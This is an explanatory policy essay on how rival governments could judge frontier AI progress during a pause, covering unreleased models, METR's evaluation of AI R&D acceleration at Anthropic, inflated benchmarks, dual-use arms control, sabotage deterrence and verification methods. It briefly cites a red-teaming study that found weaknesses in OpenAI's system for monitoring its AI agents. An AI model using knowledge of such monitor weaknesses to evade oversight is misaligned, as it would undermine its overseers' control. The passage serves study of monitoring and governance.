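Public comparisons leave out models that companies haven't released. RANE (2026) notes that the rankings placing Kimi K3 near the top excluded Anthropic's Mythos for this reason. CAISI had access to a preview version. On a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent, compared with 41 percent for GPT-5.5 and 38 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, both public models. A foreign government with access only to public models could not have measured that difference for itself.

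Delays before release can also hide part of the gap. If the leader releases each model three months after finishing it, while the follower releases its models at once, a public gap of six months means a real gap of nine months.

Outsiders also know little about how companies use their chips. For models from 2025, Epoch AI was confident in its estimate of the computing power that went into DeepSeek-R1, but it called its figure for GPT-5 speculative and had no figure for Claude Opus 4.5. The difference probably has more to do with openness than with the developer's nationality, because Epoch AI was also confident in its estimate for an open-weight model from OpenAI.

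In 2026, two American companies let outsiders see more. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes how Rein and Kaufman spent three weeks with access to OpenAI's code, internal documents and staff, and found new weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's AI agents.

The other company was Anthropic, where staff from the nonprofit evaluator METR spent 11 weeks between August and October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the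 change. Somebody counting Anthropic's chips from outside would have missed most of the acceleration.

But METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could speed up other developers.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company's August 2026 report that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. A foreign government can read METR's conclusions but can't see much of the evidence behind them, so it has to decide how far to trust an American nonprofit's judgment.

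### What nobody knows yet

METR's staff saw much more than a rival government normally could, but they were still unsure how much faster Anthropic's research had become. They estimated that it was about twice as fast but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Different ways of analysing the test scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration but was uncertain about that too. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to combine it.

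The developer and outside observers mostly share the same uncertainty about the speed-up from AI. In its public August report, Anthropic called the speed-up significant but less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. The two versions therefore differed by much less than the range METR couldn't rule out. Anthropic may be unusual, though, because it invited the evaluators in.

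The range matters a lot for an agreement because research that used to take 12 months would take about nine at 1.3 times the old pace and four at 3 times. Future progress could be even faster. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months.

Shared uncertainty about this number can support an agreement only while neither country can easily resolve it. Eleven weeks of work inside a leading company still left a wide range of possible values, which suggests that the number is not yet easy to learn.

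### Reasons to exaggerate and to conceal

AI companies gain customers and investors by looking close to the frontier. DeepSeek's own test results made V4 look about two months behind the best American models, while CAISI's results put it about eight months behind. DeepSeek had chosen which tests to report, while CAISI had committed to its tests in advance and included some that were not public. Z.ai similarly placed GLM-5.2 between two recent Claude models for coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than an older Claude model on a private programming test. Z.ai was worth $7 billion when it listed its shares in January 2026 and about $65 billion in July.

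American companies also overstate their models' scores. SPAR Research's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) found that companies' self-reported scores were about five percentage points too high, with no significant difference between the two countries.

The Soviet Union reportedly exaggerated its strength at a 1955 air show by flying the same few bombers past the crowd more than once, and American analysts overestimated its bomber fleet. Exaggerating the capability of an open-weight model is harder because anyone can test the model.

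Concealed AI capability is hard to expose because a test can show that a model is strong, but not that its developer has nothing stronger. Anthropic's redactions protected its methods from competitors, and a country planning to cheat on a pause would have the same reason to hide its best algorithms.

A pause would also change whether a country wants to overstate or understate its AI capability. At present, a Chinese company benefits from seeming close to its American rivals. During a pause, a follower that could break out quickly would want the leader to think it needed longer, because the leader would then accept lighter monitoring. The exaggerated scores of 2026 are therefore a poor guide to how countries would mislead each other during a pause.

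### When civilian and military uses look alike

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines why states have agreed to limit some technologies with civilian uses but not others. It classifies 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely each is used in the armed forces and the economy.

How easily states can tell military and civilian versions of a technology apart affects how much monitoring an agreement needs. The difficulty of telling them apart depends on what the technology looks like, whether the two versions need different development, how states deploy them, and how quickly states can convert one into the other. How widely the technology is used affects how much damage inspections can do. If it is everywhere, an inspector looking for violations will come across many unrelated secrets.

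| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to recognise | Few obstacles, as with long-range missiles | Agreements possible with limited inspections, as with warships and aircraft |
| Military use is hard to recognise | Agreements possible with intensive inspections, as with nuclear technology | Almost no agreements, as with drones, cyber weapons and space systems |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone", where states need intrusive inspections to detect cheating but can't accept them because the inspections would reveal too much.

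By these criteria, AI seems to belong in the dead zone. The same chips can train a customer service assistant or a system for planning cyberattacks, and one model may be able to do both. Banks, hospitals and armies all use AI, so inspecting it closely could reveal much more than whether a country was keeping to a pause.

The pattern doesn't prove that the difficulty of recognising and inspecting these technologies was the main obstacle. Drones and cyber weapons are also very useful, so governments may not have wanted to limit them. Vaynman and Volpe set such influences aside to study the effect of the technology itself.

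Negotiators can also choose which part of a technology to limit. SALT I, for example, limited missile launchers instead of missiles. Large clusters of advanced AI chips are easier to recognise than dangerous models and have fewer uses than AI as a whole, so a limit on them would be more like nuclear arms control, though it might miss a small project with unusually good algorithms.

### Whether sabotage can deter a hidden project

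Some strategists hope that threats could restrain AI development even without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, by attacking its data centres. The expectation of sabotage should deter states from making such a bid.

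The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals might not see a state's AI progress well enough for deterrence to work. If they watch mainly computing power, they could miss an important advance in algorithms. They could also attack an AI project that was no threat.

The threat of sabotage deters a state from a secret AI project only if its rivals are likely enough to notice the project and stop it in time. Suppose the state would gain 10 if the project succeeded and lose 5 if rivals sabotaged it. The chance of their stopping it must then be at least two thirds. If the state would lose 20, a chance of one third is enough. Harsher threats can therefore make up for poor observation, but a harsher attack also does more damage if a rival launches it by mistake.

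Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect espionage to provide much of the necessary information. Oscar Delaney, an AI policy researcher, also thinks that a country with a few spies inside a rival's leading project would know its capabilities and plans reasonably well. This is plausible while AI companies have weak security, but the companies have good reasons to improve it.

Spies would help less with what the developer itself doesn't know. A spy with the same access to Anthropic as METR's staff would still have been unsure whether research was moving 1.3 or 3 times as fast as before. Governments trying to sabotage a project just before it became decisive would have to act on a similarly vague estimate.

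Delaney doubts that better information would be enough to prevent war. Applying Fearon's theory to superintelligence, Delaney concludes that private information and commitment problems both raise the risk of a pre-emptive war, but that commitment problems matter more. Delaney thinks a country that built superintelligence alone would be more than 50 percent likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Nobody could then make that country keep its earlier promises, so a rival might attack first even if it knew exactly how advanced the project was.

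Delaney expects transparency to help on balance but warns that it could backfire if a country learned that its rival was further ahead than expected. Delaney thinks finding ways to commit is probably more valuable but very difficult. Possibilities include reliable lie detection for leaders and AI systems that refuse to help their own country dominate others.

The argument about the commitment problem is strongest when a state is about to gain an irreversible advantage. Until then, other states can still punish a broken promise, but only if they detect it. Monitoring a pause in AI development is therefore partly a way to solve the commitment problem, and poor information makes that problem worse.

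### What verification would reveal

Several proposed methods would reduce what developers know and their rivals don't. Each would also expose something else.

| Method | What a rival could learn | What it could also expose |
|---|---|---|
| Registering chips and inspecting data centres | How much computing power a country has | Targets for an attack or sabotage |
| Devices on chips that report how a country uses them | Whether a large training run is under way | Details of commercial and military work |
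| Testing unreleased models | What a country's best declared models can do | Abilities that rivals would want to copy or guard against |
| Placing evaluators inside companies | How quickly research is moving, and why | Algorithms that would help a follower to catch up |

The last of these creates a version of the transparency-security trade-off that missile inspections largely avoid. Learning how a rival's AI works might help a state build its own, whereas a count of the rival's missiles is little help in building one. Gan's follower made most of its earlier progress by copying the leader, so inspectors who passed on the leader's methods could shorten the breakout time they were supposed to measure.

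Inspectors can reduce this danger by reporting less. The X-ray scanner outside the Soviet missile factory, for example, measured only one stage of each missile. A device on a chip could in principle confirm that a training run was below an agreed size without revealing the data or the algorithm. METR's arrangement with Anthropic loosely follows the same idea, because METR published its judgment without most of the evidence. Such an arrangement would work between rival governments only if both trusted the evaluators and neither could use redactions to hide a violation.

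Counting chips would probably reveal fewer technical secrets than other ways of monitoring a rival's AI progress. It would not show the rival's algorithms or how fast its research will advance, but a country with few hidden chips would find it harder to exploit either. This safeguard would slowly weaken as better algorithms let the same hidden chips do more.
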